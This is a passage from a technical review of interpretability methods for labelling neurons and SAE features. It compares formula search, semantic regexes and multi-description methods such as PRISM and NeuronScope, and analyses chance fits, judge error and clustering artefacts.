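If the search already has a formula with an IoU of 0.40, it can discard "table or sink" without comparing any pixels. To also discard every longer formula that starts with "table or sink", it uses a higher upper limit that allows for the most any further concept could add. The search continues with the formula with the highest upper limit and stops when no remaining limit exceeds the best IoU so far. Since the limits are never too low, it can't miss the best formula.

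In the hardest test, with 1,198 concepts that often overlap, the algorithm took about 1.6 hours per neuron, slightly less than ordinary beam search. La Rosa and Gilpin report that 10% to 40% of beam-search formulas were not optimal in this setting. The table shows results for three vision models, with IoU averaged over the neurons for which the two methods gave different formulas.

| Model | Formula not optimal | IoU below the optimum | IoU with beam search | Optimal IoU |
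|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 9% | 7% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet | 39% | 28% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The two percentages differ because some formulas counted as non-optimal have the same IoU as the optimal one and only connect the concepts differently. For example, beam search returned "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room", while the optimal search returned "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit". The dataset contains no ball pit in a dining room, so both formulas cover the same pixels. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second because the images give no evidence for excluding ball pits in dining rooms. But the images give no evidence against excluding them either, and choosing between the formulas on evidence would require a picture of a ball pit in a dining room.

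More importantly, the optimal search improved little on beam search. Even for the best formula of three concepts, less than a tenth of the pixels covered by either the formula or the neuron were covered by both, so beam search was not the main reason for the poor fit. The cause must be the list of concepts, the limit of three, the activation threshold or the neuron itself.

The guarantee also covers only the images the algorithm searched. A more thorough search is more likely to find formulas that fit those images by chance. La Rosa and Gilpin tested only vision models and expect the algorithm to be slow when almost every input has several labels, as in Mu and Andreas's experiment on language.

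### Adding missing concepts

Even a perfect search can't return a concept that is missing from its list. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) therefore lets the researcher write the list. Instead of people labelling the images by hand, a segmentation model that accepts arbitrary names marks where each concept appears. A beam search then builds formulas from the marked areas.

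One neuron seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, but the standard labels included neither. The search returned "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. After the researchers added the missing concepts, the formula included them and the IoU rose. The search leaves out an added concept if it doesn't improve the fit, so a researcher's wrong guess does little harm. But each addition makes the search more likely to find a formula that fits by luck, so the researcher should score the new formula on images that weren't used to choose the concept.

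The method helps most where nobody has labelled suitable images. For a model that identifies bird species, labels borrowed from a dataset of everyday scenes produced concepts such as "pool table" and "car". With a custom list of species, colours and body parts, the IoU for the strongest activations was 0.077, compared with 0.052 for the borrowed labels. In a study with 100 participants, the custom concepts scored 4.30 out of 5 for relevance and the borrowed ones 1.51. A third method, limited to the vocabulary of another dataset, often produced "bird" or "animal". Its labels scored highest for matching the images (3.83, compared with 3.32 for the custom list) but only 2.59 for relevance, so people, too, can rate a vague label as accurate.

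An open list could include "vertical rails", which Mu and Andreas had to find by eye, but someone still has to think of it, and the segmentation model has to recognise it. La Rosa and Gilpin report that current segmentation models handle visual patterns less well than objects.

### Semantic regexes

*Semantic Regexes* replaces English sentences with a small formal language. One expression in it is

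`[:field color:]([:symbol and:]|[:symbol or:])[:field color:]`

A field matches any word or phrase from a category, so `[:field color:]` matches "green" or "black". A symbol matches an exact string. The vertical bar separates alternatives, so the part in round brackets matches either "and" or "or". The whole expression therefore matches "green or yellow" and "black and white". A lexeme matches all forms of a word, so `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` matches both "expects to" and "expected to". Other marks make a part optional or restrict a match to a context such as politics.

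The researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 SAE features per layer of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B as semantic regexes and, using two other methods, in English. They conclude that the regexes are as accurate as English, but their statistics only partly support this. They compared the descriptions on six measures for each of three SAEs, and report that the regexes were at most 5% worse than English in five of the 18 comparisons. In the other 13, the tests didn't rule out that the regexes did worse, but this doesn't mean that they did.

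| Method | Median length in characters | Identical descriptions from different samples |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic regex | 41 | 33.6% |
| English, from 5 examples with activation values | 55 | 12.2% |
| English, from 20 examples with active tokens marked | 139 | 0.0% |

The shorter English descriptions are much closer in length to the regexes than to the longer English ones, so most of the gap between 41 and 139 characters may come from the prompt rather than the language. Regexes have a clearer advantage in consistency. If two features have the same regex, a researcher can spot the duplicate at once, whereas English descriptions might call one "the word Advertisement" and the other "advertisement markers".

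Precision also helped readers. In a study, 24 AI experts read a description of a feature, then wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. They did at least as well with regexes as with English descriptions on 9 of 12 features. The English description of the "expected to" feature mentioned anticipation, and one participant wrongly concluded that a sentence that merely quoted the phrase wouldn't activate the feature. But for a feature that responds to days of the week within sentences, the regex `[:field days of the week:]` led many participants to write just "Monday", which activated the feature only weakly.

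The words inside a field are still English and just as ambiguous. `[:field musician:]` describes a feature for famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but a reader could expect it to fire on "guitarist". A field can also contain several concepts, as in `[:field dogs or tax law:]`, so counting the parts of an expression doesn't reliably measure its complexity. The language has no operator for NOT or for counting cues. It can join two or three unrelated subjects with the vertical bar, but the researchers say that the language doesn't solve polysemanticity and that strongly mixed features often produce incoherent chains of alternatives.

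### PRISM and the best of five descriptions

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* keeps ordinary sentences but writes five of them for each neuron or SAE feature:

1. The researchers run web text through the model, average the feature's activation over each excerpt, and take 1,000 excerpts spread over the top 1%.
2. A separate model turns the excerpts into vectors, and k-means divides them into five groups.
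3. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads the 20 strongest excerpts in each group and writes a short description.
4. For scoring, Gemini writes ten new texts from each description, and the researchers compare the activations on these with those on 1,000 random texts.

The score is again an AUC, here the chance that a new text activates the feature more strongly than a control text does.

On neurons of GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions reached an average AUC of 0.85. The single descriptions that Bills and colleagues had published for the same neurons reached 0.64. This compares the best of five attempts with only one, so it can overstate the gain from allowing several descriptions. The five descriptions averaged 0.65.

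The researchers also ran two controls, which show how much the choice of the best one adds.

| Source of the five descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own groups | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Groups of random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Other neurons' descriptions, shuffled | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Five shuffled descriptions, which have nothing to do with the neuron, therefore scored as well at their best as one published description written for it. Most of this can come from chance. With 10 new texts and 1,000 controls, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is

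√((10 + 1,000 + 1) / (12 × 10 × 1,000)) ≈ 0.092.

The shuffled descriptions averaged 0.52. The highest of five independent, normally distributed values lies on average 1.16 standard errors above the mean, which here is about 0.11. Sampling error alone should therefore bring the best of them to about 0.63, close to the measured 0.65.

The comparison of 0.85 with 0.65 is fairer, since both are the best of five. The difference of 0.20 is good evidence that PRISM's descriptions contain real information about the neurons. It doesn't show that five descriptions are better than one, and a further experiment suggests that part of the advantage has another source. The researchers varied the number of groups:

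| Groups per neuron | Best description | Average description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

With a single group, PRISM's one description scored 0.75, compared with 0.64 for the published description, although the confidence intervals overlap. Both scores come from one description, so PRISM's choice of excerpts or its language model may explain the difference. As the number of groups grew, the best score rose and the average fell. The best score would rise with more attempts even if the additional descriptions were no better.

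The advantage disappeared on SAE features of Gemma. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports that the best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.54, while three methods that write a single description scored 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62. The intervals overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the single descriptions were better. PRISM's descriptions averaged 0.43, which means texts written from a typical one activated the feature less than random texts did.

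### Scoring the list as one rule

The descriptions in a list are meant to cover the cluster jointly, but PRISM's comparisons report scores for the best description and the average, neither of which scores the list as one rule. A neuron could respond to five subjects, and a good description of one of them would still give a high best score. The test also checks whether texts that fit a description activate the neuron, but not whether texts that activate the neuron fit any of the five descriptions.

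A joint test would ask a judge whether at least one description is true of a held-out text, then compute the balanced accuracy. False acceptances add up across the descriptions. Suppose that a cluster has five equal parts, each with its own description, and that the judge accepts each description for 85% of the texts in its own part and for a share f of all other texts. If the judge's answers are independent, the joint test accepts 1 − 0.15(1 − f)⁴ of the members and rejects (1 − f)⁵ of the non-members.

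| Share of other texts that each description accepts | Balanced accuracy of one description | Balanced accuracy of all five joined by OR |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 58.3% | 88.3% |
| 10% | 57.5% | 74.6% |
| 25% | 56.0% | 59.5% |

Five descriptions are much better than one only if they are precise. This matters for PRISM's leading example, a GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had tentatively listed as having one meaning. PRISM's descriptions for it include quantities, personal experiences, and indefinite articles before nouns. Almost every English text contains "a" or "an", so a judge who reads whole texts would accept nearly all of them under the joint rule. Judging single tokens would work better, because most tokens are not articles.

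### NeuronScope

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also gives each neuron several descriptions, but it divides the descriptions instead of the texts. GPT-4o first writes broad explanations from the strongest examples, then splits them into sentences that each state one condition. HDBSCAN groups sentences with similar meanings, and one sentence represents each group. GPT-4o then revises each representative sentence for up to five rounds. In each round, it writes eight new versions and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations. As in Bills and colleagues' work, the score is the correlation between simulated and true activations.

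The rewriting raised the score in every layer tested, by about 0.05 to 0.10. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it rose from 0.453 to 0.508. The baseline was NeuronScope without the rewriting step. Both versions split the explanations in the same way, so the comparison shows that rewriting helps but provides little evidence about splitting. Liu and colleagues also print descriptions side by side with those from one outside method, but they don't compare scores. Each sentence gets its own score, so the scores don't measure how well the sentences work together.

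The rewriting step can choose among up to 40 versions of a sentence by their scores on held-out text. If the final score comes from the same text, part of the improvement is luck, for the same reason as with PRISM's best of five.

The final sentences can overlap heavily. One neuron received six, about:

- isolated symbols such as #;
- the plus sign, especially in records of code changes;
- the # that starts a comment in Python;
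- faulty code;
- unfinished code;
- the start of a comment line.

Three of the six sentences could apply to the same # in a program, so NeuronScope's average of about five meanings per neuron in this layer of Llama probably overstates the number of separate subjects. None of the six mentions words such as "calculate" and "compute", which the first explanation of this neuron was about.

For another neuron, the three sentences described the word "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions or events, and towns anywhere in the world. Joining them with OR is equivalent to using only the broadest one. The outside method had listed the places in the examples: Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Cookeville, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono. All eight have American public universities. "Names an American university town" might describe the neuron better than any of the three sentences, or all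 of them together.

### How many formulas fit by luck

One can calculate how easily long rules fit a cluster that has no pattern at all. Suppose that a researcher takes 30 inputs and decides by tossing a coin whether each belongs to the cluster. Any given formula matches all 30 tosses with a probability of 1/2³⁰, or about one in a billion. With the 1,105 concepts and three connectives of Mu and Andreas, the number of formulas of length three is

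3² × 1,105 × 1,104 × 1,103 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁰,

so about 11 of them match on average.

| Concepts in the formula | Number of formulas | Average number that match 30 coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,105 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 3.7 million | 0.003 |
| 3 | 12 billion | 11 |
| 4 | 40 trillion | 37,000 |

Matching all 30 inputs would be strong evidence of a real pattern if a single concept did it, but no evidence if a formula of three concepts did.

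The count includes repeats, since "A or B or C" appears in six orders. Without repeats, there are about 5.2 billion formulas of length three, and about 5 match on average. These formulas don't behave independently, because most of the 1,105 concepts would be absent from all 30 inputs, and formulas built from absent concepts all give the same answers. This doesn't change the average, but many experiments would have no match and a few would have a great many. If the formulas did behave independently, at least one would match in over 99% of such experiments.

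More inputs solve only part of the problem. It is almost impossible for any of the 12 billion three-concept formulas to match all 60 coin tosses, but researchers rarely demand a perfect match. On average, about 19,000 of the formulas would still get at least 48 of the 60 (80%) right.

A similar calculation is harder for English sentences. A proposer doesn't search every possible sentence, so the number of rules it effectively chooses from is unknown. Researchers therefore have to measure how much of a score is due to luck.

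### Safeguards against lucky rules

The simplest safeguard is the usual final test on fresh inputs. A formula that matched 30 coin tosses will be right on about half of the next ones, however many concepts it contains. Researchers must also not use the fresh inputs to decide how long the rule may be. For PRISM, a researcher could pick the best description using ten generated texts and score it with ten others.

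Random clusters show how high a score can be by chance. The researcher draws groups at random from the same collection and runs the whole procedure on each, with the same number of candidates and the same length limit. By chance alone, the real cluster would score higher than all of 99 random ones only 1% of the time.

The random groups need to be as large as the real one, because IoU depends on size. If a group covers a share p of all pixels and an unrelated concept covers a share q, their IoU is on average about

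pq / (p + q − pq).

This is 0.23 with p = 0.5 and q = 0.3, but only 0.004 with p = 0.005 and q = 0.02. In the open-vocabulary study, La Rosa and Gilpin divided each neuron's activations into five ranges. The average IoU was 0.212 for the lowest range and 0.079 for the highest. But they consider many of the formulas for the lowest range uninformative, because the search falls back on common concepts such as "person" or "building" when nothing matches. Without a control for size, these formulas look better than the ones that describe what the neuron responds to.

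A third safeguard is to penalise long rules, measuring length as the number of bits needed to write the rule down. In the formula language, a concept takes log₂ 1,105 ≈ 10.1 bits and a connective log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, so a formula with three concepts and two connectives takes 33.5 bits. The results of 30 coin tosses take only 30 bits, so a three-concept formula that matches them is longer than the list of results and doesn't summarise it.

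For rules that make mistakes, one adds the cost of listing the mistakes. If a rule is wrong on e of n inputs, the total is

cost = length of the rule in bits + log₂ C(n, e),

apart from a few bits for stating e. Each further concept adds about 11.7 bits and has to save more than that. On 200 inputs, a concept that reduces the errors from 20 to 15 saves about 17 bits, so it is worth including. One that reduces them from 20 to 18 saves about 6 and isn't.

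The same reasoning applies to lists of descriptions. If each word could be any of 50,000, it takes 15.6 bits to encode, so four additional descriptions of ten words each add 624 bits. Suppose that half the inputs belong to a cluster with five equal parts. A rule for one part misses 40% of all inputs, while a perfect list misses none. On 1,000 inputs, the list saves about 966 bits, which is more than the 624 it adds, but on 500 inputs it saves only about 481. Real English needs fewer bits per word because each word makes some of the next ones more likely, so fewer inputs would be enough to justify a list. But the example shows that a researcher needs more data to justify a list than to justify one sentence.

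A length penalty doesn't replace testing on held-out inputs, because a coined concept for "dogs or tax law" would get the same penalty as any other single concept.

### Which failures remain

The remedies suit different kinds of clusters.

| Why one short rule fails | Logical formulas | Semantic regexes | Lists joined by OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A condition is missing | Add it with AND | Add a context or a neighbouring word | No help, since a list only widens the rule |
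| There are exceptions | Add AND NOT, if the exceptions have a short description | No operator for NOT | No help |
| The parts are unrelated | Join them with OR | Join a few with the vertical bar | Works if each description is precise |
| There are many weak cues | Possible, but far too long | No operator for counting | Accepts texts with only one cue |
| No word exists | Only if someone adds a suitable concept | Only if English can describe the parts | Only if a longer description exists |

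How a list of descriptions is combined matters when the cues are weak. For the cluster defined by at least five of nine independent cues, a list of all nine joined by OR accepts every member, but it also accepts 255 of the 256 combinations of cues outside the cluster, so its balanced accuracy is 50.2%. A researcher can avoid this by counting how many descriptions match or by weighting them, as the authorship and chat-style systems did. PRISM and NeuronScope could do the same, but they would need far more examples to find the weak cues.

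None of the three remedies gives a proposer information that isn't visible in the text, so five descriptions of the owl-loving teacher's number lists would probably be no more informative than one.

### When to split the cluster

A researcher can divide the cluster and describe each part instead of lengthening the rule. If a cluster contains some texts about dogs and others about tax law, the separate descriptions take at least as many words as "is about dogs or tax law", but each part gets its own score. The separate scores show when no description fits a small part, even if a large part scores high.

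Splitting a cluster makes sense when a precise rule written from one part fails on the others, as it would if the cluster mixed dogs and tax law. PRISM divides every feature's examples into five groups, but for one Gemma feature, almost all five descriptions mentioned units of time. A rule written from one group would probably fit the other four, so that feature needs only one description.

The PRISM paper acknowledges that its fixed number of groups is a weakness. K-means returns five groups whether the examples form five separate clouds or one. A researcher should therefore repeat the division with other samples and starting points, and keep only the groups that recur. PRISM's average score fell from 0.75 with one group to 0.61 with ten, which suggests that splitting too far makes the typical description worse. If every text were its own group, each would have a perfect description that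 predicted nothing about new texts. So a researcher should add a group only if it improves predictions enough to justify the extra description, as with an additional concept.

PRISM groups examples using a separate text-embedding model, so its groups reflect similarity in that model's embeddings and could split a category like vertical rails. Grouping the examples by the full activation vectors of the model under study is a better guide to the distinctions within the studied model.

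Other clusters are better left whole. A cluster of French legal texts has two conditions but no separate parts, so its rule needs an AND. Dividing a category with a few exceptions, such as those that absorption causes, doesn't make it easier to describe. Dividing the nine-cue cluster doesn't help either, because members with cue A must still have any four of the other eight cues, and members without it must have any five. Both halves are still defined by many weak cues. Dividing further until every group shares the same five cues could take 126 groups, so one rule that counts the cues is much shorter.

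The choice between a joint rule and separate descriptions also depends on what the description is for. A researcher who wants to predict when a single neuron fires needs the joint rule, and should test it as one rule. Separate descriptions are more useful for finding out whether the model treats two subjects differently, which also requires looking at other neurons.

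## What a low best-rule accuracy says about the model

Suppose that the search for a rule ends at 58% on fresh inputs. It is tempting to reason in three steps:

1. The best rule that the search produced scores 58%.
2. Therefore no short rule fits the cluster.
3. Therefore the model groups these inputs by something that words can't express, or by nothing at all.

Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1, because the proposer may have missed a good rule or the judge may have misapplied one. Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2 either, because a longer rule may fit, as "is about dogs or tax law" does, or the cluster may reflect the clustering algorithm more than the model. Step 3 also combines two very different claims. The owl-loving teacher's number lists have a definite source that readers can't see in the text, whereas a group chosen by tossing coins has nothing to find.

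In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet described each of 64 clusters of text after seeing members near the centre and non-members from neighbouring clusters. A judge then matched new texts to the 64 descriptions and was right 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing, so the descriptions clearly contain information. The errors could come from the descriptions, the judge, or overlap between clusters. The descriptions may miss what the outer members are like, because Claude saw only members near the centre.

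### Three sources of error

Write e(r) for the error of a rule r when someone applies it correctly, meaning 100% minus its balanced accuracy. Let r* be the rule with the lowest error in the rule language, and r̂ the rule that the search found. Let d be the judge's misapplication of r̂, which is the share of members on which the judge answers wrongly about the rule, averaged with the same share for non-members. Then

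observed error ≤ e(r*) + [e(r̂) − e(r*)] + d.

The first term comes from the rule language, the second from the proposer and the third from the judge. The inequality holds because the judge's answer can differ from an input's cluster membership only if the rule's correct answer differs from that membership or the judge's answer is incorrect. This assumes that the rule has a correct answer for each input. For a vague rule such as "related to pizza", part of d is due to the wording.

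Rearranging the terms gives a lower limit on the error of the best rule:

e(r*) ≥ observed error − [e(r̂) − e(r*)] − d.

At 58% accuracy, the observed error is 42%. If the proposer's rule is 10 percentage points worse than the best one and the judge misapplies the rule 15% of the time, the best rule has an error of at least 17%, so its accuracy is at most 83%. Without knowing how well the proposer and the judge perform, a researcher can't rule out that a perfect short rule exists.

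### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of the inputs that fit a rule and rejects 90% of those that don't. Given a perfect rule for a cluster, it accepts 80% of members and rejects 90% of non-members, so the rule scores (80 + 90) / 2 = 85%. A researcher who requires 90% would discard every rule, including the perfect one.

The effect on imperfect rules follows from an equation that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out. Let θ be the share of inputs of which the rule is really true, q₁ the share of true cases that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of false cases that it rejects. The judge then accepts a share

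p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ), and so θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The second formula is the 1978 Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that act as judges, with q₀ and q₁ estimated from human-labelled examples.

For a cluster, the researcher can apply the formula separately to members and non-members. If this judge accepts 66% of members and 24% of non-members, the observed balanced accuracy is 71%. The rule is actually true of (0.66 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 80% of members and (0.24 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 20% of non-members, so the corrected balanced accuracy is 80%. In general, the judge's mistakes multiply the balanced accuracy's distance from 50% by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.7 here.

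The same correction raises 58% only to 61.4%, so this judge can't be the main reason for such a low score. For a perfect rule to score 58%, the judge's q₀ + q₁ − 1 would have to be 0.16, which is a balanced accuracy of 58%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when q₀ + q₁ − 1 is small. Even if q₀ and q₁ are known exactly, an uncertainty of 2 percentage points in the observed score grows to about 3 points when q₀ + q₁ − 1 is 0.7, and to 12.5 points when it is 0.16.

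The correction also assumes that the judge is equally reliable on members and non-members. The judge may be less reliable on non-members if they are hard negatives, because borderline cases are harder to judge. The human-labelled examples should therefore come from both groups.

### Checking the judge against people

To estimate q₀ and q₁, people have to apply the same rule to the same inputs as the judge. *RouterInterp* (2026), which explains how a type of language model distributes tokens among its specialised parts, includes a check of this kind, in which two people and the judge labelled each example independently. The judge agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, although the study was small.

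A model judge can agree well with people on one question and less well on another. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) measured agreement between human and model judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.86 for whether an explanation got the task right and 0.75 for the quality of the description, but only 0.48 for whether a plan to test the explanation was sound. People also agreed less with each other on the plans. A judge that is reliable for "mentions a court ruling" may therefore be much less reliable for "has a friendly tone", so a researcher needs to check both kinds of rule.

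Checking the judge against a second model is cheaper than checking it against people. *From Input to Output* (2026) scored explanations of 250 SAE features with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and then with GPT-5.6-Sol. The models agreed on whether an explanation should pass in 87.1% of cases on one score and 80.4% on another. When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, but they can also agree because they made the same mistake. Human checks need not be expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) cut the estimated cost of a large crowdsourced study of vision neurons from $108,000 to $720.

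### Planted clusters and stronger proposers

A researcher can measure the proposer's share of the error with planted clusters. These are groups of inputs that the researcher selects using a known rule, matched to the real cluster in size and type of contrast set. The judge first applies the known rule, then the rule the proposer writes from examples.

Suppose these two scores are 85% and 78%. With the judge described above, 78% corresponds to a corrected score of 0.5 + 0.28 / 0.7 = 90%, so the proposer's rules are 10 points worse than the planted ones. If the real cluster is no harder for the proposer, the best rule for it would score about 61 + 10 = 71%. The inequality gives a higher limit, 83%, because it allows for the worst case, where every mistake by the judge falls on an input that the rule classified correctly.

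The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted clusters resemble real ones. A proposer that easily recovers "mentions a court ruling" may still miss a rule that requires at least five of nine cues, so the planted rules should include conjunctions, disjunctions and weak cues. The researcher should also compare the proposed and planted rules by the inputs they cover, not by their wording. In an example from *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), the true rule was "larger than a blue object", and GPT-4 stated "large and (blue or yellow)". Despite the different wording, GPT-4's rule had a likelihood of 0.78, compared with 1.0 for the true one.

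Language models have often failed to state rules that exist. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) used lists of words with simple planted rules, such as "the input repeats a particular word." The researchers chose tasks on which models of the time could state only a small fraction of the rules, to leave later models room to improve.

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested about 1,200 concepts with newer models. One model labelled texts according to a prompt, for example by whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model saw only the labelled texts and wrote a prompt that could have produced the labels. The first model then labelled new texts with each prompt, and the researchers compared the two sets of labels.

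Recovery worked best for local patterns such as a joke's surprise ending. It was harder for properties of a whole text, such as how coherent a story's invented world is, though the trend across models suggested that stronger ones might succeed. For concepts tied to identity and social groups, such as "comic voice", the trend levelled off. Every set of labels came from a written prompt, so these failures don't show that no description existed. The first model may have followed its prompt badly, or the second may have failed to recover it. People showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that the models struggled with. People can apply a concept without being able to define it, but their agreement suggests that the limit lies partly in the models.

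The choice of proposer can make a large difference. In a test in *SAEExplainer*, three people read explanations of 50 features and chose which of two similar texts activated each feature. On average, they were right for 87% of the features with SAEExplainer's explanations and 63% with those from another method, Activation Oracles. Guessing would give 50%.

How the data is presented to the proposer also matters. In *LangLasso*, Buchmüller, Collaris and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini describe groups of penguins from their measurements, sex and island. One group was split evenly among the islands. The model reported the even split when given summary statistics, but not when given a sample of the raw data or all of it. It missed that another group contained several species with all three inputs, although its description from the statistics mentioned "broad variability". These groups come from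 a data table rather than a neural network, but their known structure makes the proposer's mistakes easy to see.

If a stronger proposer, more examples or a different contrast set raises the score on fresh inputs, the earlier rule was not the best one. If several strong proposers all stop at about the same score, the limits of the rule language become a more likely explanation for the low accuracy. An exhaustive search can show whether a better rule exists when the rules are formulas over a fixed list, but there are too many possible English sentences to try them all.

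### When the clustering is at fault

K-means can put similar inputs in different clusters even when the division plays no role in the model's computation. Suppose a cluster has 100 members. Seventy belong to a stable core, and the other 30 are half of a group of 60 borderline texts that the algorithm split. The contrast set contains the other 30 borderline texts and 70 unrelated ones. If a reader can't tell the two halves apart, a rule that fits only the core classifies 70% of the cluster and 100% of the contrast set correctly, for an average of 85%. A rule that also fits the borderline texts gets 100% of the cluster and 70% of the contrast set right, which gives the same average. A short rule is unlikely to do better, even if the core can be described perfectly.

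To check for this, the researcher reruns the clustering with new starting points and on a different sample of texts, then uses both sets of centres to assign the same held-out texts. If the original cluster and the most similar new cluster each have 100 of these texts and share 60, their IoU is 60 / 140 = 0.43. The 60 shared texts are a better target for a rule than either cluster. For SAE features, the equivalent check is to retrain the SAE.

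A cluster can also recur in every run without marking a distinction that the model uses. If the activations form one continuous cloud, ordered perhaps by text length, k-means may cut it in the same places each time. To test a boundary, a researcher can move an input's activation vector across it, make an equally large move in the same direction within the cluster, and compare how much each changes the model's output. If both moves change the output by similar amounts, the boundary has no special importance, at least for the outputs measured.

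An internal pattern can be informative even when intervention doesn't support it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A model could classify the training strings perfectly by checking either that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses were equal or that the parentheses were properly nested. New strings with equal numbers but incorrect nesting showed which rule each model had learned.

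Some attention heads, which control how much each position in the text draws on others, tracked the nesting in the training data. Models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. But when Li and colleagues switched heads off, they found that some of these heads had made the models less likely to apply the rule. A researcher who looked only at interventions would have dismissed a good predictor of the models' behaviour.

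### A classifier trained on the text

When a rule scores badly, the text may not contain enough information to pick out the members. To check, the researcher can train a classifier on texts labelled as members or non-members and test it on the same held-out inputs as the rule. A weighted sum of single words is a good first choice, because its largest weights may suggest a rule. A fine-tuned language model can learn more complicated patterns.

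If the classifier scores 95% and the best rule scores 58%, members differ from non-members in some regular way that the rule doesn't describe. It could be a topic the proposer overlooked or a slight difference in how often "the" occurs. The work on telling language models apart by their writing showed that a classifier can be almost perfect even when no one has a short description that does as well.

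A low score for the classifier is less informative. The model computes its activations from the text, so membership in a cluster of activations always depends on the text, and a copy of the model would classify every input correctly. So a classifier that fails had too few examples or too little capacity. If its score still rises when the researcher doubles the number of examples, the low score isn't evidence that the cluster is incoherent. A group formed by source, such as the owl-loving teacher's lists, is different, because some of its texts could also have come from another source.

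The classifier can also succeed for the wrong reason, by learning how the researcher prepared the examples. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) trained a small network on text snippets from Neuronpedia to predict where a feature is active, given the feature's explanation. A copy trained without the explanations scored 83% as high on held-out snippets. Neuronpedia had cut most of the snippets so that the strongest activation fell in the middle. When Chen tested the first network on ordinary stretches of text, its score fell by 63%. Researchers should therefore cut members and non-members to length in the same way.

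### Examples in place of a rule

In another baseline, the judge sees the examples the proposer saw, but no rule, and decides which new inputs belong with them. The judge and the test inputs stay the same, so the comparison shows how much accuracy the judge loses when a rule replaces the examples.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, made this comparison for SAE features of two vision models. For each setting, they chose 1,000 features and five pairs of images per feature. The vision model represented the two images in each pair similarly overall, but one activated the feature much more strongly. GPT-5.6-Terra had to pick that image using a text description of the feature, the images that activate the feature most, or those images together with some that activate it little. The table shows its accuracy for features of DINOv3, one of the two models, on four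 image collections. Guessing would give 50%.

| What the judge sees | NABirds (birds) | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet (general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Strongest examples | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Strongest and weak examples | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |

Examples did better than text in all eight combinations of model and collection. The same language model wrote the descriptions from the strongest examples, so the difference between the first two rows shows how much information its descriptions lost. The difference is clear for birds and cars, where the features often concern fine details, but on ImageNet it is small enough to be due to chance. The third row isn't a fair comparison with the first, because the language model never saw the weak examples. A description written from both strong and weak examples might have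 narrowed the gap.

People can also recognise a feature from examples alone. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested 56 features from SAEs trained on a small language model. A person saw five short texts, four of which activated the feature, and had to pick out the one that didn't. Average accuracy was 65%, compared with 20% for guessing. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a feature can be interpretable even if nobody has put its meaning into a sentence. They were the human raters in their own study. They also didn't test written explanations of the same features, so the study doesn't show how many features people could recognise but not describe.

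The scores depend heavily on which model is the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, but Llama 3.1 8B found the odd text only 27% of the time. A researcher who used the smaller model would have concluded that most of these features were close to meaningless.

If a judge can recognise members of the group from examples but not from any rule tried so far, the group is recognisable but nobody has yet put it into words. It may still be more than one concept. A judge who sees examples about dogs and about tax law can compare each new text with the nearest example, so the examples work like a list joined by OR. To check whether the group is a single concept, the researcher can show examples from only one part of it and test the judge on the other parts.

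Examples don't always work better than rules. In Menon and Srivastava's study of classifier errors, people did better with a description than with examples. Spangher and colleagues expected examples to help with concepts that their models couldn't convey in explanations, but found only limited evidence that they did. If the judge fails with both rules and examples, it may need more examples, or it may be unable to detect the difference from the text.

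### From results to likely causes

The checks are most useful in combination, because each rules out some explanations but leaves others open.

| Result | Likely cause | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| The judge scores badly on planted clusters even when it receives the correct rule | The judge misapplies rules | Compare its answers with people's, correct the score or replace the judge |
| The judge applies planted rules well, but the proposer doesn't find them | A weak proposer or too few examples | Use a stronger proposer, more examples and closer non-members |
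| One sentence fails, but a longer rule succeeds on fresh inputs | A rule language that is too narrow | Allow OR, exceptions or counting |
| Rules fail, but examples work | A recognisable group without a description yet, or several parts | Show examples of one part and test on the others |
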